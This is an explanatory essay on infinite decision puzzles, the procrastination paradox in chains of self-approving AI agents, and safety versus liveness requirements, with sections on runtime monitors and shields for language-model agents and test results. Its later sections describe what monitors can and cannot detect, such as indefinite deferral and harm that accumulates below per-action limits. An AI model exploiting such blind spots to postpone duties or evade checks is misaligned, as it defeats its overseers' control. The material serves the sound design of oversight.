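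Eve has no best set of pieces, so this proof fails for her. Adding a missing piece improves any set, but taking the whole apple is worse than taking none of it. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that in infinite cases rationality does not require choosing the dominant option for each part of a decision. They suggest that Eve take some very large finite number of pieces.

#### Deciding one piece at a time

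Now suppose that Satan offers the first piece after one minute, the second half a minute later, the third a quarter of a minute after that, and so on, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. If each offer took a full minute instead, Eve would go on eating forever and the penalty would never arrive. According to the abstract of *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, the change from simultaneous to sequential decisions can be "the difference between riches and ruin."

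If Eve can bind herself, she can commit at the start to taking the first million pieces and no more. If she can't, her best choice depends on how she thinks each choice will affect her later ones. If she is confident that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the others, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it.

The hard case is one where Eve can't bind herself and is sure that her present choice never influences her later ones. Satan's argument is then sound for every piece, and Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires her to take them all. Planning to stop after a million pieces wouldn't help, because she can't bind herself to the plan, and after the millionth piece, taking one more would still be better than stopping.

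Taking every piece also passes both single-stage tests we applied to the buttons. Taking a piece never lowers the value still within Eve's reach, and if she refused one piece and took the rest, she would only lose that piece. In this respect the apple is a harder case than button B, where pressing once is better than never pressing. Whether Eve takes infinitely many pieces doesn't depend on any one piece, so no test of a single change can detect the disaster.

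Arntzenius and colleagues try to make their conclusion easier to accept by replacing Eve with an infinite line of advisers. Each sits in a separate cubicle, decides about one piece, and cares only about Eve's interests. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, and whatever they do, Eve is better off with piece 37, so he should advise taking it. For the same reason, every other adviser should advise taking his own piece.

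He might object that the others probably think as he does, so his own refusal would be a sign that they will refuse too. An *evidential* decision theorist, who values an act by what one should expect on learning that one has done it, would count this as a reason to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this reason because they are *causal* decision theorists, who count only what the act brings about.

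The comparison works only as far as Eve resembles the advisers. Unlike people in separate cubicles, a single agent usually remembers its earlier choices and forms intentions that affect its later ones. But Arntzenius and colleagues believe that agents who really have no influence over their later choices may be ruined "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind." They consider the ability to bind oneself useful but not part of being rational.

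Someone who writes Eve's policy in advance faces the all-at-once version of the problem, because a policy settles what she does about every piece. "Take the first hundred pieces and refuse the rest" is a good policy, and Eve is safe if she follows it. The danger returns if she reconsiders at each piece whether to take or refuse it, or if a new agent, approved by the previous one, makes each decision.

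### Small slips and small words

Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that even a firm resolution may not be enough. Suppose Eve resolves to refuse every piece, but each time she still has a one in ten million chance of taking it, independently of the others. Because the offers never run out, she takes infinitely many pieces with probability 1 and has to leave the Garden. She would have done better to take every piece, since by her resolution she gives up nearly the whole apple and still has to leave. Binding herself doesn't help if she can still slip in the same way. To be safe, she needs the chance of a slip to shrink fast enough with each offer. If it halves each time, for example, then with probability 1 she will slip only finitely often.

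Arntzenius and colleagues also discuss Fred, who has to say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single word affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent every time. He says "0" every time and wins nothing. Unlike an agent that never presses button A, Fred couldn't have done better by changing any single choice.

They answer that the story leaves out whether Fred could have formed an intention at the start to say "1" every time. If he could have, and this would have made him more likely to win, he was irrational not to form it. If he couldn't, or if he formed the intention and was unlucky, he made no irrational decision. Either way, they look for the fault in a particular decision. They acknowledge that philosophers who accept standards of rationality for whole sequences could call Fred's sequence irrational even if none of its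 decisions is.

The slips that ruin Eve would save Fred. If he has a one-in-ten-million chance of saying "1" by mistake on each occasion, he wins the prize with probability 1.

### Is it an excuse that binding would have helped?

Meacham objects to blaming Eve's ruin on her inability to bind herself. He argues that this defence of standard decision theory relies on a general rule he calls the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if the result arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

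Meacham says that "binding" could mean either an extra option that takes the agent straight to the outcome of a whole plan, or the willpower to carry out whatever plan the agent makes. He argues that only the extra option would help Eve. If she follows standard decision theory at every piece, she will take the million-and-first piece however strong her will is, because refusing it would violate the theory.

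But giving Eve an extra option changes her problem. Meacham compares this with the puzzle "Death in Damascus". A man knows that Death, a very reliable predictor, has predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. As soon as he decides on Damascus, he has reason to think Aleppo would be safer, and vice versa. Some philosophers suggest that he choose by tossing a coin. If Death can't predict the coin, the man survives with probability 1/2. But this doesn't explain what he should do if he has no coin, and Meacham thinks the appeal to binding has the same flaw.

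In a sequential version of this puzzle, which Meacham takes from Reed Richter, the man ends up worse off after a finite number of steps. He starts in the desert halfway between the cities and chooses a direction at every step. As he approaches one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he turns back. He wanders for four extra hours, tired and thirsty, until he has to head for the nearest city before jackals come at nightfall. His preferences never change, though his beliefs do, and binding himself to either city at the start would have spared him the wandering.

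Meacham accepts a weaker excuse. If an agent that can't bind itself would get into trouble under every theory, the trouble isn't a fault in any particular one. But he thinks other theories can avoid the trouble, and he constructs one, *cohesive decision theory*, in which the agent always does what it would have wanted to bind itself to do, given its initial beliefs and values.

Because no plan is best for Eve, Meacham allows any plan whose value is close enough to the upper limit. If the margin is one billionth, she may plan to stop after 30 pieces, 31, or a trillion. Whichever piece Satan offers, some acceptable plan includes taking it. So if the pieces arrive one at a time, Eve can obey the rule at every piece, following a different acceptable plan each time, and still take the whole apple.

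Meacham notes that his rule permits Eve to stop but doesn't require it. He says the theories of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen can require her to stop if she has already planned or committed to stopping. Once she has settled on a plan, the fact that other plans would have been just as acceptable no longer gives her a reason to continue.

### Should we judge plans instead of choices?

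McClennen called his proposal *resolute choice*. A resolute agent chooses a plan at the start and carries it out, even if it might choose differently when considering a later choice on its own. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes his description of this as a "cooperative arrangement" between the agent's present and future selves. According to the paper, these selves should find it easier to cooperate than separate people would, because they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. They can cooperate by ruling out certain decisions or by obeying recommendations from earlier selves, possibly only up to a point.

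Mostly following a plan to stop after a million pieces wouldn't be enough to save Eve. Her later selves share all her interests, but each can correctly observe that one extra piece would do no harm. She can safely make one exception, or a thousand, but if she allows herself one in every thousand pieces, she takes infinitely many. She needs a plan that limits the total number of exceptions.

Arntzenius and colleagues object that a standard for whole sequences could not motivate anyone, because an agent always faces a particular decision at a particular time. If every one of its choices is rational, they think decision theory gives no further grounds for criticism. A defender of resolute choice can reply that "I planned to stop here" is a reason the agent can act on at that moment. But to act on it, Eve must refuse a piece when she knows that taking it would give her more apple and change nothing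 else. The two sides agree on the facts and disagree about whether having made a plan can outweigh the extra apple.

To criticise an agent for a sequence of choices, we also have to look at its whole policy, including what it would have done in other circumstances. In an example from *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025), an agent invests and then pulls back, which leaves it worse off in every possible state of the world than if it had never invested. This can still be rational if, for example, the agent expected news after investing and would have continued if the news had been good. Eve can't use this defence, because she knows from the start what taking every piece will lead to.

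Rules that judge plans have the opposite weakness when an agent can't keep to its plan. Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best plan is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go, even though she will probably drink there. Eve is in the same position if she is prone to the slips Dreier describes. If we value her plans as though she will follow them perfectly, stopping after a hundred pieces looks excellent, but she will slip infinitely often afterwards and lose the Garden. We avoid this mistake if we value each plan by what will happen if she adopts it, including her slips.

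### Does ruin prove that the agent was irrational?

Philosophers often use an agent's losses to argue that its preferences are irrational. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a cent for each swap, and after three swaps would have the original drink and three cents less. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*, and many take it as evidence against circular preferences.

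Eve's preferences are not circular, since we can give every set of pieces a number and she always prefers the set with the higher number. Yet Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, argue that agents like her are still open to a money pump. Eve starts with no apple and accepts one piece after another, because each looks like an improvement. She ends up with the whole apple but loses the Garden, so she would pay to return to having no apple, and Satan could then start again.

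Bartha and colleagues trace such cases to discontinuity at infinity. The value of the first *n* pieces approaches 1 as *n* grows, but the value of all the pieces is −9. Such a drop can occur without an explicit penalty. In "Rouble trouble", another puzzle that Arntzenius and colleagues discuss, a bank repeatedly gives Donald ten numbered roubles on condition that he burn the lowest-numbered one he has. His pile grows by nine roubles each time. If he accepts infinitely many offers within an hour, he ends up with nothing, because he has burned every rouble.

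Bartha and colleagues consider several solutions, including binding and *deliberative dynamics*, where an agent works out which option looks best, revises its beliefs about what it will do, and repeats this until those beliefs stop changing. This could help Donald in "Trumped", because he would realise that he was going to accept every deal and would then refuse one. But it can't help Eve if her choices don't influence one another, because taking the present piece is still better whatever she comes to believe about the others. Bartha and colleagues conclude that if the proposed solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid.

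Arntzenius and colleagues reach a narrower conclusion about *Dutch books*, which are sets of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. They argue that Dutch books prove nothing in infinite cases, because an agent can approve of each deal in an infinite package without having to approve of the whole package. They leave open how much such arguments prove in finite cases. Rejecting only the infinite cases seems a better response to the apple than rejecting all money-pump arguments, since swapping tea, coffee and juice involves only three trades and three drinks.

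Limiting the number of trades is not enough to prevent such losses. Arntzenius and colleagues describe two lottery tickets, A and B, whose prizes have no upper limit and whose expected values are infinite. Whatever A turns out to be worth, B is worth more on average, and the reverse is also true. If A is worth $4, for instance, B is worth $8 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 4/7, for an average of about $4.57. An agent who sees that A is worth $4 therefore pays a cent to swap A for B. The organisers then erase the agent's memory of A's value and show it B's, and it pays a cent to swap back. It has lost two cents and gained nothing. The unlimited prizes make this loss possible with only two trades.

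Bales defends causal decision theory against Satan's Apple without relying on binding. The charge against the theory assumes that agents are irrational if they knowingly end up with a worse sequence of choices than they could have had. But for Eve, every sequence is worse than some other, so by this standard she would be irrational whichever theory she followed. Bales also rejects the charge that she is irrational because she ends up worse off than she began, since he sees no reason to give her starting position special importance.

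This answers the demand that Eve do as well as possible, but a critic can demand less of her. Stopping after a hundred pieces falls short of the upper limit by less than 10⁻³⁰, while taking them all falls short by 10. Arntzenius and colleagues themselves say that when no option is best, we should rank the options. Taking the whole apple comes far below stopping after a hundred pieces on any such ranking, so the critic can still object to a theory that leads Eve to take it all.

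Fred's problem is different because he has a best plan, which is to say "1" every time. Causal decision theory allows him to say either "1" or "0" each time. Now suppose the prize is worth 10 and Fred also gets a bonus of (1/2)^*n* for saying "0" on the *n*th occasion. If his choices don't influence one another, the theory requires "0" every time, for a total of 1. With the bonus, no plan is best, since he can always gain a little by putting off his first "1", so Bales's reply applies again. But every plan that wins the prize is worth at least 10.

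## Is a chain of agents safe if each one approves the next?

An agent that never presses button A breaks every tie by waiting, without checking that anyone will ever press the button. Requiring it to prove that someone will eventually press the button before it waits may not fix this. If the proof relies on what later agents will prove, the agent can have a proof at every stage and still wait forever.

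### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky (2013) wrote up the idea in *The Procrastination Paradox* after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI agents. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) give a simple version in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. As with button A, the agent wants someone to press the button and doesn't care when. We can treat the agent at each stage as a separate agent and the next one as its *successor*, whether it is the same program or a rewritten one.

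Each agent presses by default. It waits only if one of its components, the *suggester*, supplies a formal proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing, and another component, the *verifier*, confirms that the proof is valid. This looks safe, because the agent either takes the default action or does something that is provably no worse. But the suggester can argue as follows:

1. If agent 1 waits, agent 2 will either press or wait.
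2. If agent 2 presses, the goal is achieved.
3. If agent 2 waits, it has a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing, so it has proved that someone will press later.
4. Whatever agent 2 has proved is true.
5. Someone will therefore press in either case, so agent 1 may wait.

Agent 1 accepts the proof that someone will press the button, and waits. Agent 2 is in the same situation, so it accepts the same proof and waits too. Every later agent does the same, so nobody ever presses the button.

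The fault is in step 4. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2's proof is correct, but that proof depends on the same assumption about agent 3's proof, and so on without end. A comment on the forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compares this to a proof by induction with no base case.

### Why an agent can't vouch for its own proofs

Step 4 is normally unavailable because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. A *formal system*, such as ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. When proofs are encoded as numbers, such a system can express statements about its own proofs. A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true.

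To show that its own proofs can be trusted, a system would need to prove "if this system proves A, then A is true" for every statement A. By *Löb's theorem*, a system with enough arithmetic can prove this implication only for statements it can already prove. A system that proved the implication for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

For any sentence A, the proof uses a sentence L that means "if this system proves L, then A". Suppose the system can prove "if A is provable, then A". Reasoning inside the system, suppose also that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then A" is provable, and so is "L is provable", so A is provable. A then follows from the implication we supposed the system can prove. The system has therefore proved that if L is provable, then A, which is what L says, so it has proved L. It can then prove that L is provable, and A follows.

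Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency is a special case. If A is "0 = 1", trusting a proof of A amounts to claiming that the system never proves a contradiction.

In the button example, A is the statement "waiting is at least as good as pressing". A system that includes step 4 can prove A even though A is false. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such a system would also prove that every available action is at least as good as the default, so the agent could justify any of them.

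An agent that uses only ZFC cannot take step 4, so it finds no proof that it may wait, and it presses the button. But for the same reason it cannot approve obviously harmless changes to itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this difficulty in *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI, and the Löbian obstacle* (2013). A *tiling* agent can approve successors of its own design, which can approve further successors, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

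*Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, considers successors that may be far more intelligent than the agent. The agent can't work out everything such a successor will do, so it needs some general reason to trust the successor's reasoning.

The obstacle also affects the *Gödel machine*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than staying unchanged. The machine cannot prove that its axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, every statement would be provable from them, and the unchanged machine might happen to adopt the best possible policy. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the machine can't rule out this possibility, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

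Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives an example of the obstacle that doesn't involve any rewriting. A machine may act only after proving a statement A. It builds an assistant that uses the same axioms, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can now conclude that A is provable, but not that A is true. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it can already conclude that the check will succeed, so it can't act if the proof is too long to check.

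Weaver points out that letting the machine act whenever it knows that A is provable isn't enough, because it might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. The button agent's conclusion about its successor has this form, since the successor will either press the button or have a proof that someone will.

### Letting the paradox back in

Löb's theorem only prevents a system from proving its own soundness, so each agent could use a different system. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed an endless series of systems, each of which proves that the next one is sound. An agent that uses the first system can approve a successor that uses the second, and so on forever.

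Fallenstein (2013) notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these systems are consistent but not sound. Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that any such series has only *nonstandard models*, meaning that the axioms can hold only in a number system with extra "numbers" larger than all of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

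In the button problem, agents with these systems can prove that someone presses the button at some stage, although nobody presses it at stage 1, 2, 3 or any other ordinary stage. This isn't a contradiction, because the axioms allow a press at a "stage" that no agent ever reaches, one whose number is larger than every ordinary number.

Weaver uses a weaker notion than truth, calling a statement *assertible* if it has a perfect rational justification. His system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, but not that every assertible statement is true, so it avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. He lets the machine act on "A is assertible" whenever it could act on A. This allows the machine to rely on its assistant's report, on a proof too long to write out, and on "either A is true or A is provable".

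A successor that acts on its own is harder to approve. In Weaver's solution, the first agent only has to prove the statement "the goal will be achieved" with *k* copies of "it is assertible that" in front of it, rather than the statement itself. The second agent's proof has *k* − 1 copies, the third's has *k* − 2, and so on forever. An ordinary whole number can't go down by one forever, so *k* has to be nonstandard too. Weaver suggests thinking of it as an unspecified, very large number, and doubts that the problem has any standard solution.

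Weaver's scheme doesn't seem to get the button pressed either. Before activating its successor, an agent has to prove that the successor will take some approved action, but activating a third agent counts as one, so each agent could activate another without any of them pressing the button. Weaver also mentions a more cautious arrangement in which the successor only proves theorems. The first agent can use the results but has to do all the acting itself.

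Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't necessarily help. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to get around the Löbian obstacle in this way has the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

### What do the repairs give up?

#### Trust that runs out

The simplest repair is to give each successor a weaker system than its predecessor's. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be ZFC plus the assumption that whatever ZFC proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent with T₇ can approve a successor with T₆, which can approve one with T₅. An agent with T₀ cannot approve another hand-over on these grounds. In the button example, a chain that starts with T₇ can wait for at most seven stages, so one of its agents presses the button by stage 8.

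The level of trust counts down with each hand-over, which supplies the base case that the paradox lacks. But the designer has to decide in advance how many hand-overs the agent will need. Fallenstein and Soares treat keeping the same program as a kind of rewrite, so even an agent that never changes uses up a level at every stage. They do not consider this approach a satisfactory solution.

#### Goals that only forbid harm

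Fallenstein found an endless chain of sound systems in which each proves that the next is consistent, but not that everything the next one proves is true. System *n* is ordinary arithmetic plus an axiom that the next system is consistent unless *n* encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Assuming that ZFC is consistent, a mechanical check shows that any particular *n* encodes no such proof, so system *n* can prove that system *n* + 1 is consistent. No system in the chain can prove this for all *n* at once.

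Consistency is enough for a goal such as "do not destroy the world". Suppose a successor proved that its action would never destroy the world, but the action did destroy it. The destruction would happen at some finite stage, so if a computer could simulate the world, a long enough calculation would show it. The successor's proof system could then prove both that the world survives and that it doesn't, which would make the system inconsistent. The predecessor has already proved that the system is consistent, so it can trust the successor's claim.

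This argument doesn't work for the goal "someone will press the button eventually", because if nobody ever presses it, there may be no finite calculation that shows this. So Fallenstein's agents can keep approving successors forever only if their goal forbids something, and an agent might achieve such a goal by doing nothing.

#### Deadlines and discounting

A designer can write a deadline into the goal, such as "someone presses the button by stage 100". At stage 100, waiting no longer achieves the goal. But the agent at stage 99 still can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent and that a successor with the same axioms will therefore wait. Fallenstein's chain solves this problem, since a finite calculation can check any claim about the first hundred stages. Because the chain's systems are sound, an agent waits only if someone will press the button in time.

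A deadline works much like binding the agent to act by a certain date, and the date is just as arbitrary. With a deadline at stage 100, the agent would also treat a press at stage 101 as worthless, although its owner might have been equally happy with it.

Fallenstein and Soares show that discounted goals can also work with Fallenstein's chain. Discounting limits how much distant stages can add, so if a claim that one plan is at least as good as another is false, it fails at some finite cutoff. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to press at once, but this changes the original goal, under which the timing of the press didn't matter.

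Some doubt about whether anyone will press later would also break the tie. But an agent with such doubts would refuse to hand over even to a better successor when the expected improvement is too small to make up for the risk.

### How far does the result reach?

Fallenstein and Soares left a fully satisfying solution as an open problem. Some later work uses expected values instead of proofs. A 2025 theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport gives conditions under which an agent has no reason to change how its future self makes decisions. One condition is that the agent knows its future self will choose the best available action.

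*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this condition by allowing an error of up to ε. The error does not grow in the proof, so no self-modification looks more than ε better than staying the same. The same bound has to hold in every situation a modification could lead to. The error disappears only if the agent's knowledge of its future choices keeps improving.

Demski is also studying when one reasoner should trust a different one. According to his mentor page at MATS, a research training programme, he models human scientific and philosophical progress as one *logical inductor* and AI progress as another. A logical inductor is an idealised program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time.

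The procrastination paradox concerns idealised agents that act on proofs, are indifferent to delay, and assume that whatever their successors prove is true. Fallenstein and Soares concede that it isn't realistic for an agent to reason about the physical world through formal logic. They defend the model because logic is a natural tool for reasoning about a successor's code, and because they expect similar problems in other frameworks. The failure of Christiano's system supports this expectation, but that system is also idealised. We would need evidence from present AI agents to know whether they keep passing a task along without doing it.

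Some current coding agents rewrite their own code, but they choose among the new versions by test scores. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (ICLR 2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues find that a version's score on coding tests doesn't reliably show how much it can improve itself further. They propose a different measure, inspired by the biological idea of a *clade*, an ancestor together with all its descendants.

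## Which long-run requirements can be checked at a finite stage?

Fallenstein's agents could trust their successors with the goal "do not destroy the world" but not with "someone will press the button eventually". Computer scientists found the same difference when they tried to prove programs correct. In 1977 Leslie Lamport described two kinds of requirement, *safety* and *liveness*, which need different kinds of proof.

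### Safety and liveness

A requirement in this sense sorts endless runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. (A run that stops also counts as endless, with its last state repeated forever.) Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made Lamport's two kinds precise:

- A *safety requirement* is one whose every violation is already visible at some finite stage. After that stage, no continuation could satisfy the requirement.
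- A *liveness requirement* is one that any finite history can still go on to satisfy.

"Never delete the backup" is a safety requirement, because once the agent deletes the backup, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "Eventually report" is a liveness requirement, because an agent that hasn't reported after a million stages still could.

The distinction between safety and liveness requirements does not depend on how dangerous a violation would be. For example, "never use a semicolon" is a safety requirement, and "eventually turn off the gas" is a liveness requirement.

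Many requirements are neither. "Make no payment until the manager approves, and get that approval eventually" forbids one thing and demands another. Alpern and Schneider prove that every requirement is the conjunction of a safety requirement and a liveness requirement. For any requirement P, we can construct the two parts as follows:

- S accepts a run if each of its finite histories could still be continued to satisfy P.
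- L accepts a run if the run satisfies P or violates S.

A run that satisfies P passes both S and L. A run that passes both must satisfy P, since the only other way to pass L is to violate S. S is a safety requirement because any run that fails it has a finite history that can't be continued to satisfy P, and every continuation of that history also fails S. L is a liveness requirement because every finite history has a continuation that passes L. If some continuation satisfies P, that continuation passes L. If none does, every continuation violates S and therefore passes L. In the payment example, S forbids any payment before approval, and L requires that approval come eventually unless a payment has already been made without it.

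They also prove that every requirement is the conjunction of two liveness requirements. Suppose an agent either works or idles at each stage, and has two rules. One is "never delete the backup, or work at every stage from some point on". The other is "never delete the backup, or idle at every stage from some point on". After deleting the backup, the agent could still satisfy either rule but not both, so together the rules amount to "never delete the backup". However, someone who checks each rule separately will never find a violation at any finite stage.

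### What can a monitor conclude?

A *monitor* is a program that reads an agent's history and gives a verdict on a requirement after each stage. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, uses three verdicts. The requirement is *violated* if no continuation of the history could satisfy it, *satisfied* if every continuation would, and *undecided* otherwise. Later stages can't change either of the first two verdicts.

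The table gives four requirements for an office agent. The last is that its spending must average at most €10 per stage in the long run.

| Stage | What the agent does | Never delete the backup | Eventually report | Return to the user infinitely often | Average at most €10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns to the user | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 2 | Reports | Undecided | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided |
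| 3 | Spends €5,000 | Undecided | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided |
| 4 | Deletes the backup | Violated | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided |
| 5 to 1,000,000 | Idles | Violated | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided |

The monitor can detect a deletion, but it can't confirm that the agent will never delete the backup as long as the agent could still do so. With "eventually report", the monitor can confirm that the requirement is met once the agent reports, but it can't establish a violation while a report is still possible. Computer scientists call this a *co-safety* requirement, because whenever a run satisfies it, this can be confirmed at some finite stage.

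The monitor cannot determine at any finite stage whether the agent will meet the other two requirements. The agent may stop returning to the user after any number of returns, or still return infinitely often after a long absence. The spending limit is a liveness requirement by Alpern and Schneider's definition, although it sounds like a prohibition. After any history, the agent can bring its long-run average down to 0 by never spending again, or up to €20 by spending €20 at every later stage.

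Bollig calls a requirement *monitorable* if, after every finite history, some continuation would lead to a verdict of violated or satisfied. All safety and co-safety requirements are monitorable. Requirements that something happen infinitely often are not, and Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2015) use one as their standard example in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) explains that no finite history can violate a liveness requirement, so if none can confirm it either, a monitor can never reach a verdict. The same reasoning applies to requirements on the long-run average.

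Even a monitorable requirement may never get a verdict. If the requirement is that the agent eventually report, an agent that never reports leaves the monitor undecided forever. In other cases, a verdict can become impossible, as with "report at stage 2, or report infinitely often", a version of one of Bollig's exercises. If the agent reports at stage 2, the requirement is satisfied. If it doesn't, only the second half remains, and no later finite history can settle whether the agent meets it.

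Many requirements can be written in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide whether a given requirement in this language is monitorable, so designers can find this out in advance.

These verdicts assume that the monitor knows nothing about the agent and so must treat every continuation as possible. A monitor with a model of the agent can sometimes conclude more. For example, if it knows that the agent logs off permanently after reporting, it can conclude from the report at stage 2 that the agent will return to the user only finitely often.

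### Adding a deadline

The requirement "report by stage 100" can always be checked by stage 100. However, like a deadline for pressing the button, this deadline is arbitrary and rules out some acceptable runs.

A repeating deadline does the same for "return to the user infinitely often". The designer can require the agent to return at least once in any 100 consecutive stages, which is a safety requirement. An agent that returns at stages 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, doubling each time, returns infinitely often, but it stays away between stages 128 and 256, so the monitor reports a violation at stage 228. A longer interval would only postpone the violation because the gaps between visits keep growing, so any fixed interval rules out some runs that satisfy the original requirement.

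### Adding up small harms

A limit on single actions can miss harm that accumulates. Suppose an agent that runs a factory may release up to 1 litre of solvent into a river at a time, and the river can absorb 500 litres a year without lasting damage. In one year the agent makes 1,000 releases of 0.8 litres. Each is within the limit, so a monitor that checks releases one at a time never raises an alarm, but the river receives 800 litres.

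"Never let this year's total exceed 500 litres" is a safety requirement, because the year's total can't go down again. If a monitor keeps a running total, the total reaches exactly 500 litres at release 625, and the monitor detects a violation at release 626. If it checks each release in advance, it can stop release 626.

The designer could instead lower the limit to 0.5 litres per release, which would keep 1,000 releases within the total. But this would forbid a single release of 0.8 litres in an otherwise clean year, and it would fail if the agent made 1,001 releases at the limit. If the number of releases has no bound, no limit per release above zero can guarantee that the total is met.

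A limit on the running total can also replace a limit on the long-run average. Suppose the office agent's total spending after *t* stages must never exceed 10*t* + 1,000 euros. The extra €1,000 adds 1,000/*t* to the average, so any agent that obeys this rule has a long-run average of at most €10. As with deadlines, the checkable version is stricter than the original. An agent that spends €2,000 at the first stage and nothing afterwards breaks the rule, although its long-run average is 0.

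### Blocking actions before they do harm

A monitor that reports a deletion after it happens cannot save the backup. A *shield* checks each action before the agent carries it out, and blocks or replaces it if necessary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presented an algorithm that builds shields from requirements written in temporal logic.

A shield has to block actions that make the forbidden event unavoidable later, as well as those that cause it immediately. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner must never run out of power away from its dock, and driving one metre uses one unit of charge. It is 4 metres from the dock with 5 units left. If it drives a metre farther away, it will still have 4 units but will be 5 metres from the dock and unable to get back, so the shield has to block that move.

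The usual method for finding such positions treats the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. It marks every state in which the requirement is already violated. It then marks every state from which the agent can't be sure of avoiding the marked ones, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. From any unmarked state, the agent has at least one action that leads to an unmarked state whatever the environment does. The shield allows only such actions, so an agent that starts in an unmarked state never violates the requirement, however long the run and however bad its policy. This guarantee depends on an adequate model of the environment, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* names the need for one as the method's main downside.

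The guarantee also holds for a vacuum cleaner that never leaves its dock. Adding "eventually clean the floor" to the requirements doesn't change this. The shield blocks an action only if a violation would be unavoidable afterwards, and staying in the dock for another hour never makes cleaning impossible. For the same reason, the shield would allow every wait by an agent that never presses button A.

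### Temporal rules for language-model agents

Since 2025, several research groups have built shields for agents that run on large language models. These agents act through *tool calls*, which are requests to other software, such as booking a flight or issuing a refund. A shield can check each call before the software carries it out. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying what such agents must do. It also identifies a limitation in temporal logic's yes-or-no verdicts, because the safety of an agent that behaves randomly is a matter of probability.

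*AgentSpec* (2025) introduced rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, if the agent is about to make a payment and the amount is above a threshold, the system asks the user to confirm.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the sequence of calls. One rule is that the agent must confirm a customer's identity before it looks up an order. Whenever the model proposes a call, the paper's system, Agent-C, uses a logic solver to check whether the history, with that call added, could still continue without breaking a rule. If it couldn't, the model has to generate a different call.

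The tests of Agent-C simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of airline tasks in which the agent obeyed every rule rose from 70 to 100 per cent. The share in which it also completed the task rose only from 42 to 43.5 per cent, so in more than half of the tasks the agent broke no rules but still failed. The smaller model Qwen3-32B gained more, with compliance on the shop tasks rising from 38 to 100 per cent and completion from 26 to 53 per cent. Its average time across both sets of tasks rose from 333 to 480 seconds.

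Agent-C can also express rules about what must happen later, such as closing every file that the agent has opened. On its own, such a rule never causes Agent-C to block a call, because the agent could still close the file afterwards. If the agent tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C marks the run as ending in an error. Agent-C guarantees compliance only for runs that end without this error.

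#### Reminding the agent of unfinished duties

ContrAgent, which Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) present in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, does more about unfinished duties. If the agent must eventually confirm every refund, that duty stays pending until it does. When the session ends, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any pending duties and counts those the agent still leaves undone as violations. The designer can also set a deadline of one stage by requiring the confirmation to be the agent's next action, in which case ContrAgent rejects any other action. ContrAgent also keeps running totals, such as refunds issued, but only within one session. A yearly limit like the one on solvent would need a total that carries over between sessions.

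Xiao and colleagues tested it with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash on customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. The rules permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent not told the rules | 91% | 32% |
| Agent told the rules | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
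| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The second language model was about as safe as ContrAgent, but mostly because it blocked so much. ContrAgent notably reduced completion only in healthcare, from 90 to 83 per cent. There the agent could have tried again after ContrAgent told it a call was blocked, but it didn't. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent was developed from, so an independent test would be useful.

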